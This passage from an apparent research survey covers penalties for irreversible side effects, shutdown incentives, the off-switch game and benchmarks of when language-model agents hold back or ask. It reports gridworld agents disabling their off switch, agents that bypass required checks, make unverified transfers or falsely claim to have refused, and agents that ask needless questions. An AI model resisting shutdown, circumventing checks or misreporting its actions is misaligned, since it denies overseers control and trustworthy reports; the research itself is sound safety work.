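On a small grid with traps, raising the threshold Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut these manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. In a simulated task of pushing a puck, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually earned as much reward. It has two drawbacks that matter for irreversible harm. The agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one, so the first accident still happens. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a wine glass or pushed a block out of reach.

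In the box puzzle, if the agent pushes the box to the right and later pushes it back, the agent ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the starting state exactly. By this standard both routes are irreversible. A strict ban on irreversible acts would keep the agent from reaching the goal. A flat penalty for them would be the same on both routes, so the agent would take the shorter one and jam the box in the corner.

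### Counting the states an act puts out of reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, confirmed that a flat penalty fails the box puzzle and proposed one that grows with the damage. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d

where r is the task reward, d measures how much the agent has changed the world, and β sets how heavily that change counts. (This β has nothing to do with the miss rate in Wald's test.) Their measure is called relative reachability:

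d = (1/N) Σₛ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

N is the number of possible states, c is the current state, and b is the baseline state, for example the one the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. In the simplest version, R(x; s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s at all and 0 if it can't. The penalty is therefore β times the share of states that the agent could reach from the baseline but can't reach from the current state. A second version also counts states that have become slower to reach.

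Suppose a box can stand on any of four squares, two of them beside a wall, and that the agent's own position doesn't matter. If the agent does nothing, it can still move the box to all four squares. If it pushes the box against the wall, it can slide the box along the wall but never move it away, so the box can reach only two squares. Then d is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5 and the penalty is 0.5β. If the push earns a task reward of 1 and the only alternative is to do nothing, the agent won't push the box if β is greater than 2.

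A much smaller β is enough if there is a harmless way to do the same task. If a detour leaves all four squares available and reduces the reward by 0.1, the agent takes it once β exceeds 0.2. With β between 0.2 and 2, the agent takes the detour if there is one and otherwise does the task despite the penalty. A penalty can therefore let an agent break eggs for an omelette while still deterring it from breaking a vase on the way to the kitchen.

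In the box puzzle, relative reachability brought the agent close to the best possible hidden score. However, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β in each puzzle, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best hidden score, a measure that the designer of a real robot would not have.

### Keeping other goals attainable

Relative reachability compares every state with every other, which is impossible in a large world. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with a set of extra goals that the agent never has to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect on extra goal i if it took action a and then worked towards that goal alone. Their method, attainable utility preservation, trains the agent on

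r − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

where λ plays the part of β. Suppose there are two extra goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing now. If a push leaves the first at 10 and cuts the second to 4, the deduction is λ × 6/20 = 0.3λ.

Turner and colleagues chose the extra goals at random, and five were enough for the box puzzle. They reason that a stuck box or a broken machine makes most goals harder to reach, so it probably also makes the designer's intended goal harder to reach. An agent that keeps random goals attainable will therefore tend to keep the intended one attainable too.

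If λ is too high, the agent does nothing useful. In these puzzles the run ends when the agent reaches its goal, which makes all the extra goals worthless. Finishing therefore brings a deduction of the whole of λ and earns 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes once λ is above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers start with a high λ and lower it until the agent begins to do its job. Designers don't need the hidden score to do this.

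*SafeLife*, a computer game built on Conway's Game of Life, was the first serious test outside toy puzzles. Its patterns of cells live, die and spread by simple rules, and it has billions of possible states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, judged that neither relative reachability nor attainable utility preservation was ready for a world this large and changeable. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) made attainable utility preservation work there with a single extra goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. They counted damage to green patterns unrelated to the task. The table compares their agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

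| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A penalty does not always reduce performance on the task, though the benefit varied a lot. The agents played mostly in the worlds they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase as the number of worlds grew. As λ rose well above its usual setting, the agent first became more cautious and then stopped moving. Because the penalty only shapes what the agent learns, it does not prevent serious mistakes during training.

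### Choosing the baseline

All these penalties compare the world with a baseline, and a badly chosen baseline rewards strange behaviour. The simplest baseline is the world as the agent found it. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a grid-based sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. Agents with a relative reachability penalty or an attainable utility penalty took the dish off the belt to prevent this, although the customer's meal had nothing to do with their own task.

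The second choice of baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the dish alone. But suppose the agent's job is to rescue a vase about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so rescuing it counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. In the tests, many agents collected the reward for saving the vase and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

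The third choice, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent receives one penalty for moving the vase, when it also earns the reward, and then has no reason to undo its work. This baseline can miss delayed harm, because an agent that drops a vase from a tall building has already let go by the time the vase breaks. The usual remedy is to simulate some way into the future and compare what happens if the agent acts with what happens if it does nothing.

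Even with that remedy, the stepwise baseline can fail. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for that predicted damage when it opens the door. But once the door is open, the baseline of doing nothing includes the broken vase, so the agent avoids no further penalty by closing the door. The paper therefore returns to a baseline in which the agent had never acted.

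That choice gives the agent a reason to close the door, but it can also bring back the problem of the rescued vase, because in both cases the agent undoes an effect of its own action. People want it to close the door but not to undo the rescue, and designers can't write a penalty that distinguishes the two without including some information about what the task was for.

Doing nothing may also be a poor baseline. In earlier work, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car, so spilling something inside it would not count as damage compared with that baseline. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but the designer would have to define such a default for each kind of task.

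### Averaging over future tasks

Side effects matter, according to Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 account, because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They therefore add a reward for being able to do other tasks. At the end of the current task, it is

β Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i, and Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do that task from state s. Each future task is to reach some particular state. Vᵢ(s) is 1 if the agent is already there and falls towards zero with the number of steps needed.

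In the example with four squares, suppose the next task is to put the box on one of them, and each is equally likely. If distance doesn't matter, the expected value of the next task is 1 before the push and 0.5 after it, so the agent loses 0.5β, as it did under relative reachability. If the only possible future task is to restore the starting state, the formula becomes a plain reward for reversibility.

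The probabilities make this method more flexible. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the next task will need the box beside the wall. The push then loses only 0.1β, so an agent that earns 1 for pushing will push unless β exceeds 10.

Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary agent that has done nothing so far, to stop the real agent from taking the sushi. The real agent gets full credit for a future task if it could finish at least as soon as the imaginary one. It therefore gains nothing by preserving options that would have disappeared anyway. They prove that, in worlds where nothing happens by chance, this removes the incentive to interfere.

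The table gives the average number of mistakes per run. In the last two puzzles, the agent collects coins that vanish when it picks them up, so it can't do its job without irreversible steps.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase hit | Box in corner | Two boxes, two coins | Three boxes, three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
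| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for returning to the start failed as soon as the task needed an irreversible step. Picking up the first coin forfeited the whole reward, so the agent then had no reason to be careful with the boxes. The exact calculation of future tasks made no mistakes with a baseline, but it ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle that puzzle, but it still left about one box stuck per run. These results support the idea more strongly than any version of it that could run on a real robot.

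### Learning which acts are irreversible

The methods so far need a simulator or a great deal of calculation to work out what the agent can still reach. Others try to learn irreversibility from experience. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, let an agent act at random and trained a function h that tends to rise as time passes. Broken vases stay broken, so states with more of them come later and get a higher h. The agent then receives

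r − β · max(h(new state) − h(old state), 0)

With this measure, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is about a hundred times the penalty for breaking one. But an agent that acts at random explores a complicated world poorly, and may never come across the irreversible acts that matter. If the experience came from a craftsman who mends pottery, h might instead treat broken vases as naturally becoming mended ones. The formula also has no baseline, so it penalizes the agent for irreversible changes whoever makes them, and the agent in the restaurant would again have a reason to save the sushi.

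In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) had the agent learn to recognize irreversible acts while it worked on its task. They trained a neural network to predict which of two moments from the agent's history came first. If the network predicts the order with confidence, the change between the two moments is probably irreversible. A glass is always whole before it is broken, but a door goes from open to closed about as often as from closed to open. One version of the method deducts reward for acts that look irreversible, but the agent can still take them if the gain is large enough. The other version rejects such acts and makes the agent choose again. In simple tasks, the method eliminated side effects even without access to the task reward.

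Grinsztajn and colleagues proved that an act the agent always reverses gets a reversibility score of at least one half. A score near zero therefore shows that the agent seldom reverses the act, but not that it couldn't. The guaranteed minimum is much lower for acts that the agent could reverse if it tried. If the agent takes every available action at least 5% of the time, an act it can undo in three steps is guaranteed a score of at least 0.05³/2, or only 1 in 16,000, so in practice it could look much like an irreversible one.

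A person can teach a machine which states are irreversible by labeling them. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents a method, called PAINT, that keeps the number of labels small. If a robot knocks a mug off a table, every state before the fall is reversible, and every state after it is irreversible until someone picks the mug up. The person can therefore label the middle state of a run to see which half contains the fall, then repeat with that half until the fall is found. A run of 1,000 steps takes about ten labels. In a maze, 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states.

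PAINT gives every irreversible state the same low value:

(r_min − ε)/(1 − γ)

Here r_min is the lowest reward the task can give, ε is a small extra penalty, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward loses value with each step of delay. The formula gives the total discounted reward the agent would collect if it received slightly less than the worst possible reward at every step forever. If r_min is 0, ε is 1 and γ is 0.99, the total is −100. Actions that lead to such a state then look worse to the agent than any action that avoids it.

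The agent also learns to predict the labels, and it requests a reset when it predicts that the current state is more likely irreversible than not. It requested 80 resets on a simulated task of moving a mug and 124 on one of inserting a peg, roughly one per 25,000 steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many.

PAINT saves people's time, but the agent requests help only after the mug has fallen, so the method works only if someone can put the mug back. Xie and colleagues also assume that the best policy never needs to leave the reversible states, which excludes tasks like the omelette and coin examples. PAINT gives all irreversible states the same low value, so unlike relative reachability, it doesn't distinguish between breaking one vase and breaking a hundred.

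### Penalties and the value of waiting

Quasi-option value exists only when the agent will learn something before it chooses, but none of the fixed penalties depends on whether it will. In the example with four squares, the penalty for the push is 0.5β whether the agent will find out tomorrow where the box should go or never find out. If it will never find out, it gains nothing by waiting, so the penalty makes it too cautious.

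A fixed penalty also gives the agent no reason to find out whether an act would do harm. Suppose a software agent earns 1 for deleting a table and the penalty for the deletion is 3. It leaves the table alone. If it asks the user and the user says that the table is useless, deleting it still earns 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent's choice stays the same. Since no answer could change that choice, asking would only use up a step. An agent that weighed the expected harm instead would expect almost none after the user's answer, and would delete the table.

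The reward for future tasks comes closer to an option value. In the model of the planner with a tract of wild land, the expected value of the second period is E[B₂(1, θ)] if she develops the land, and E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] if she preserves it and will know θ by then. The sum Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s) has the same form as the second expression, with the next task in place of θ, because it averages the best the agent could do on each task. If F and β are accurate, the agent loses as much future value from an irreversible act as the planner would.

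The formula nevertheless assumes that the agent will learn its next task when the current one ends, without giving anything up, and that nothing it does can bring the news sooner. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its options open, but still has no reason to ask about the table today.

Turner and colleagues leave the learning to the designer. In their account, the designer watches the agent, notices a mistake in the reward and corrects it, and the agent's restraint ensures that the correction doesn't come too late. This division of labour is sensible if someone is watching, but an agent gains nothing by keeping every option open for a correction that never comes.

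These penalties also differ from the theory in how they treat the harm that comes from waiting, pqD in the earlier notation. With a baseline of inaction, doing nothing incurs no penalty by definition, so that harm counts only if the task reward includes it. Designers of a cleaning robot can usually ignore it. If the designers of a guard robot left it out, the robot would have no reason to prevent an attack, however many people the attack killed.

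### When a penalty protects the agent

An agent that has been damaged or switched off can't reach any new states. A penalty on lost states may therefore make the agent's own shutdown a side effect to avoid.

The four squares show how this depends on the baseline. If someone switches the agent off, the box stays where it is, so one of the four squares remains available. The table gives the penalties, assuming that they still apply after the shutdown and that blocking the shutdown keeps all four squares available.

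| Baseline and measure | Accept shutdown | Block shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, losses only | 0.75β | 0 |
| Inaction, which leads to shutdown, losses only | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction, which leads to shutdown, losses and gains | 0 | 0.75β |

With the first baseline and a β of 3, the agent would give up to 2.25 in task reward to stay switched on. With the second, the penalty favours neither outcome, but the agent still blocks the shutdown because it can earn task reward only while it is on. The third counts gains as well as losses. Staying on gives the agent more ability than doing nothing would have, and at a β of 3 the penalty for this outweighs a task reward of 1, so the agent allows the shutdown. This is why Turner and colleagues penalise any change in what the agent can achieve, including improvements.

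The test used a grid where someone switches the agent off after two steps unless it disables the switch. The best outcome is for the agent to accept the shutdown and leave its task unfinished. The agent disabled the switch under relative reachability and under a version of attainable utility preservation, both of which counted only losses. Under the full version of attainable utility preservation, it left the switch alone.

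That success depended on looking far enough ahead. Suppose the only extra goal is to stay on, which earns 1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, the goal is worth 250. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so the goal is worth 249. The difference is only 1, although the real choice is between 250 and almost nothing. The full version avoided this error because it could use a perfect simulator to follow the effects of inaction until the shutdown. A version that learned by trial and error, with no simulator, disabled the switch unless λ was above 1, and at that level it never finished any task.

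Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar test in their 2018 work. With the inaction baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility agents disabled the switch when penalized only for losses, but not when penalized for both losses and gains. With the starting state as the baseline, none of their agents disabled it, although Turner and colleagues' agent with that baseline did. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents left the switch alone because disabling it was irreversible. They also report that the results don't carry over to the off-switch puzzle by Leike and colleagues, where an interrupted agent stays stuck in place and the run continues. These results show that the choice of penalty can create or remove a motive for self-protection, but the effect depends on details as small as how a grid represents being switched off.

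Counting gains has a price too. Krakovna and colleagues warn that it can discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

Arkin argued for patient robots on the assumption that a robot could give its own safety a weight w close to zero. A penalty for making states unreachable can unintentionally raise w, because a destroyed robot can't reach any states. A robot trained with this penalty therefore has a reason to shoot first when someone threatens it, unless the baseline used to measure the loss removes that reason.

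### What recent work has kept

The experiments above date from 2017 to 2022, and the largest took place in a video game. *Learning to Undo* (2025) keeps the idea of estimating reversibility from experience but lists four weaknesses in the method of Grinsztajn and colleagues. One is that their network compares moments only within a fixed stretch of time, so it can overlook acts that take longer to undo. Another is that the method applies one threshold everywhere, which must be retuned for each new environment. *Learning to Undo* uses a simpler running estimate instead and adds a rollback step that lets the agent return to an earlier state after a mistake. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without resets, cites both *Leave no Trace* and the work of Grinsztajn and colleagues.

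Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. They fault the original method for requiring the agent to learn how well it could do on every extra goal, offering no principled way to set λ, and giving no guarantee about how often harm occurs. They keep the form of the penalty, which adds up how far an action's scores differ from those of a cautious default. The scores can now come from any source, such as a smaller model that checks whether an action is safe, so the penalty no longer has to refer to reachable states.

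They also replace the fixed λ with one that changes after every action:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm just observed, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.01 and η is 1, λ rises by 0.99 after a complete failure and falls by 0.01 after a safe action. In the long run, the average harm settles at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets.

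This solves the problem of choosing λ when people can tolerate an occasional mistake, but it works much less well for irreversible harm. The rule lowers λ after every safe action, so unless the agent would be harmless without a penalty, λ keeps falling until something goes wrong. If λ starts at 10, it reaches zero after 1,000 safe actions. If the first failure deletes the only copy of a company's records, raising λ afterward won't recover them.

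## Machines that pause and ask before acting

An irreversibility penalty can stop a machine from deleting a table, but it gives the machine no reason to find out whether anyone wants the table deleted. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that has such a reason, because it aims to do what is best for a person without knowing exactly what that is. The machine can act at once without oversight, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the act and letting the person either allow it or switch the machine off.

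Suppose the act has a 0.6 probability of being worth 10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine defers to a person who always judges correctly, she allows the act only when it is good, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine therefore does best by leaving its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to Good's argument that free information cannot hurt, where the information is the person's decision.

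Real people make mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the act is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

This falls to zero when e is 3/7, or about 43%. If she errs more often than that, the machine should switch itself off without consulting her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

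Deferring to a person helps only because their decision depends on whether the act is good. If something stopped the machine at random, waiting would never be better than both acting right away and switching itself off. Deferring to a person who can't judge the act is not much more useful than waiting for a random stop. In one of the paper's examples, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool with no other passengers should not let the toddler switch it off.

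### A machine that is sure of its values

The main objection is that the more certain a machine is, the less it gains by deferring. The table keeps the same payoffs and changes only the probability the machine assigns to the act being good.

| Chance that the act is good | Best option without deferring | Deferring to a faultless person | Deferring stops paying if she errs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
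| 0.6 | Switch off: 0 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | Act: 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | Act: 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | Act: 10 | 10 | 0% |

A machine that is 99% sure should bypass anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time, and one that is certain gains nothing from asking even a faultless person. The chances in the first column are the machine's own estimates, so a machine that is wrongly certain will bypass the person as readily as one that is rightly certain.

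Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that designers should give the machine an accurate amount of uncertainty. Too little uncertainty makes the machine hard to correct, and too much makes it useless, especially if it has many acts to choose from. But this relies on designers getting the machine's beliefs right. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Carey showing that a machine with wrong beliefs about people's values or rationality can resist correction even within this framework.

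Another reply is that a machine can know what a person values and still lack facts she has. A software agent may be certain that its user wants a tidy database without knowing that the accountants rely on an old table. But the machine may also know things the person doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) found that even when the person is perfectly rational, a machine assisting her sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, because she may stop an act she would have allowed if she had known more.

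Designers could instead reward the machine for shutting down, by giving it as much as it would have expected to get by staying on. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version of this and finds it brittle, because the machine may still gain by avoiding situations in which someone could press the button, or by turning itself into an agent without a button. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems suggesting that the difficulty is general. Agents that satisfy some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so.

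Neth (2025) shows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that even an uncertain machine might not defer to a person. Suppose an assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice accepts nine times out of ten, and the bookings she accepts are worth 45 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only 0.5 more than booking at once. If Rob mishears her answer more than about 1.2% of the time, asking is worse.

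Neth adds that some designs would assign no value to the answer. A machine that uses ranges of probabilities may reject free information, like the doctor who did better by not looking at her patient's address.

The off-switch game gives designers a good reason to build uncertainty into a machine, but it doesn't protect anyone from a machine that is confident and wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a machine with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. So the power to stop an irreversible act has to come partly from controls the machine can't reach.

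### Learning from a mentor

A deployed machine faces a long series of decisions and should need less help as it learns. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether a machine can safely ask for less help over time when some mistakes are irreparable. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. This agent asks for help before acting, unlike PAINT, which asks after the mug has fallen.

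Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the chance of getting through the whole run is the product of these chances, so small risks add up. An agent with a 0.01% risk per round survives 10,000 rounds only about 37% of the time. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of getting through the run minus the agent's. They want both regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

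Without further assumptions, a machine cannot guarantee that it will avoid catastrophe if the share of rounds in which it asks its mentor a question approaches zero. Its worst-case regret then approaches 1, which means that in the worst case catastrophe is almost certain, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. Each section has its own correct action, and an answer about one doesn't help the agent with the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It can learn the correct action in at most 1,000 sections, so it has to guess in about nine rounds out of ten, and half its guesses are wrong. In one version of the construction, a wrong guess carries at most a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its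 chance of finishing without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

Plaut and colleagues escape this result with two main assumptions. The mentor's policy has to belong to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. (In technical terms, the set has a finite Littlestone dimension, or it has a finite VC dimension and the situations are not too concentrated.) The other assumption, local generalisation, is that advice about one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

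|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in situation x, m(x) is what the mentor would do there, and L is a constant.

The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's action, and it occasionally asks her at random to improve the predictions. Before acting on a prediction, it looks for a similar past situation in which it asked her and she took the same action. If it finds none close enough, it asks her. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the check for unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. With suitable settings, the number of mistakes multiplied by the harm per mistake goes to zero as T grows.

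### When a mistake changes what comes next

The first model is only about avoiding catastrophe, and it compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations. But a real mistake can put an agent in a worse situation permanently. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward. An agent on its own can't tell which is which without trying one. Some definitions of regret would count an agent as successful even after the wrong choice, because it then does as well as anyone could from there. Plaut and colleagues run the mentor and the agent separately from the same start and compare their total rewards, so the wrong choice counts against the agent at every later step.

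The earlier assumptions remain, and local generalisation must now also apply to what happens next. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar state, the probabilities of the next state must be close to those the mentor's own choice would have produced. The agent starts with no other knowledge, nobody ever resets it, and the number of possible states can be infinite.

The proof has three steps:

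1. Take a learning algorithm that needs to see the right answer every time, and show it the answer only in randomly chosen rounds. It makes more mistakes, but the number grows slowly.
2. Add the rule of asking in unfamiliar states, which makes each mistake less harmful. Call the bound on the total expected harm δ. It approaches zero as the run gets longer.
3. Show that an agent with a small δ also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

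For the last step, the proof adds and subtracts the reward the mentor's actions would earn in the states that the agent reaches:

regret = (mentor's actions in her own states − mentor's actions in the agent's states) + (mentor's actions in the agent's states − agent's actions in the agent's states)

The first bracket measures how much worse the agent's states are. Each action may shift the probabilities of the next state away from the mentor's, but these shifts add up to at most δ over the whole run. At any step, the agent is therefore at most δ more likely than the mentor to be in a bad set of states. If reward is between 0 and 1 per step, this lowers total reward by at most Tδ. The second bracket measures how much worse the agent's actions are in the states it reaches, and is at most δ if similar states also give similar rewards. So regret is at most (T + 1)δ, and the average regret per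 step approaches zero.

The approach can be extremely slow. If n numbers are enough to describe a state, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, the agent needs 100 million steps to bring that share down to 1% when n is 1, and 10⁴⁴ steps when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded examples.

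The agent also has to recognise unfamiliar states perfectly, which is an unsolved problem. The mentor must answer before the agent acts, and the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as she does, so if she would delete the table, the agent may learn to delete it too.

### How language-model agents behave

Language-model agents aren't guaranteed to stop when they should, so researchers have to test whether they do. *AgentAbstain* tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated workplaces. The two tasks in a pair are the same except for one change that makes going ahead wrong, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the sound task and refuses or asks for clarification on the altered one. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero.

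| Model | Sound tasks completed | Altered tasks held back | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Agents that were better at completing tasks were not generally better at holding back. On average, the models correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that involved changing records or sending money, and in 61.8% of tasks that only involved writing a report. An agent that weighed irreversible harm should have held back clearly more often when the task involved changing records or sending money.

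Agents often acted too soon. When a user asked for a flight to be cancelled and rebooked, seven models cancelled it before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In tasks where the problem emerged only partway through, 74% of failures happened after the agent had seen the evidence in a tool's output. In 2.6% of the runs in which agents should have held back, they acted and then told the user that they had refused. In another 17.8%, they did no harm but stopped without a clear explanation, so the user wouldn't know what to fix.

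*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) attributes such behaviour partly to training and testing that reward agents for finishing. One widely used database test checks only the final state of the records, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing ID scores as well as one that looked it up. Some tests of web agents give zero both to an agent that holds back and to one that leaks a user's credit card number.

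Agents may also lack a good way to express what they are unsure about. A single confidence score can't distinguish a hard task from an incomplete request, although only an incomplete request calls for a question. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents give two scores, one for confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request seemed. Agents had to ask before acting if the second score was 0.5 or higher.

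Matsnev tested five models on online shopping and simulated household tasks, after removing details from half of the requests so that one might say only "put a mug somewhere". On the household tasks, the extra score improved F1, a measure that penalizes both needless and missed questions, by an average of 73% over a method with a single score. The table shows GPT-5.1's results on those tasks at three thresholds for asking.

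| Threshold | Share of its questions that were needed | Share of incomplete requests it caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 90% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 48% |
| 0.75 | 99% | 4% |

With a higher threshold, models avoid needless questions but miss almost all the incomplete requests. Models also differ greatly at the same threshold. At 0.5, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp caught 93% of the incomplete requests, but about four in ten of its questions were needless.

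The threshold for asking should depend on the stakes. If a wrong guess does ten times as much harm as a question, the agent should ask whenever a guess has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it does a thousand times as much harm, the agent should ask at 0.1%. This requires reliable estimates, but GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions exceeded its success rate in every test. The extra scoring also seemed to distract the agents slightly, since average task success across all the tests fell from 28.6% to 27.0%.

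### Questions whose answers would change nothing

Newer models can make the opposite mistake. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models 4,320 problems about sharing out objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people. In one type of problem, a group is choosing an apartment, and one member's preference between two options is missing. The model should ask for that preference only if it would change which apartment is best, and otherwise choose without asking. If no apartment meets the budget and the commuting limit, more information about preferences won't help, and the model should propose the smallest permitted change to the limits.

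Information has no value if it can't change the choice, so the model should act without asking if some action is acceptable under every possible preference.

Half of the problems called for acting. GPT-6-Astra failed on about 14% of these (303 errors) and less than 1% of the rest (18 errors). Claude-5-Sonnet failed on about 22% of the problems that called for acting (468 errors) and about 4% of the rest (83 errors).

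The wording of the instructions affected these decisions. On a subset of 2,160 problems, GPT-6-Astra chose correctly 92.6% of the time with the original instructions and 94.6% when they spelled out what an answer had to contain. Accuracy rose to 97.6% when the model also had to give evidence, such as the action it would take under each possible preference. Once the instructions were explicit, reminding the model that it could intervene made little difference. Before an agent sends a question, a developer could have it write down what it would do after each possible answer. If every answer leads to the same action, the agent can skip the question.

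The results are compatible with those of *AgentAbstain*, in which models acted too readily. Li and colleagues stated the uncertainty openly and listed asking as one of a few options, and their models had no tools and nothing to damage. In *AgentAbstain*, agents had to notice the problem themselves, and in 37% of the pairs it appeared only after they had started work. The 17 models tested there also didn't include GPT-6-Astra or Claude-5-Sonnet. Models may ask too much when someone points out an uncertainty and too little when they have to find it themselves. A general instruction to be more or less careful could therefore fix one error and worsen the other.

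### Which acts need approval

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose three conditions under which software should block an agent's next step, each with its own remedy:

- The request lacks something the step requires. If a user says "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why.
- The agent can't confirm a fact that the step depends on, such as whether its last change went through. It should run one limited check and hand the job to a person if the check fails.
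- The step creates a commitment or has a large effect, and nobody has approved it specifically. The agent should state the consequences and ask for approval.

One proposal is for the operator's policy to list the steps with large effects, so that the decision doesn't depend on how the agent interprets the request. In tests covering 144 scenarios and seven families of models, the proposed controls blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and scored 75% to 92% for usability where the action was authorised. About one hazardous action in ten got through, which may be acceptable when the result is a wrong calendar entry but not when it is losing the only copy of a company's records.

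These controls protect people from an agent that is wrongly certain only if the agent can't get around them. In *AgentAbstain*, Claude Opus 4.7 used a different tool to avoid a required check, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made simulated $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. An instruction in a prompt is therefore weak protection against an irreversible act. It is safer to withhold the password or permission until a person approves the step, and to block other routes to the same result.

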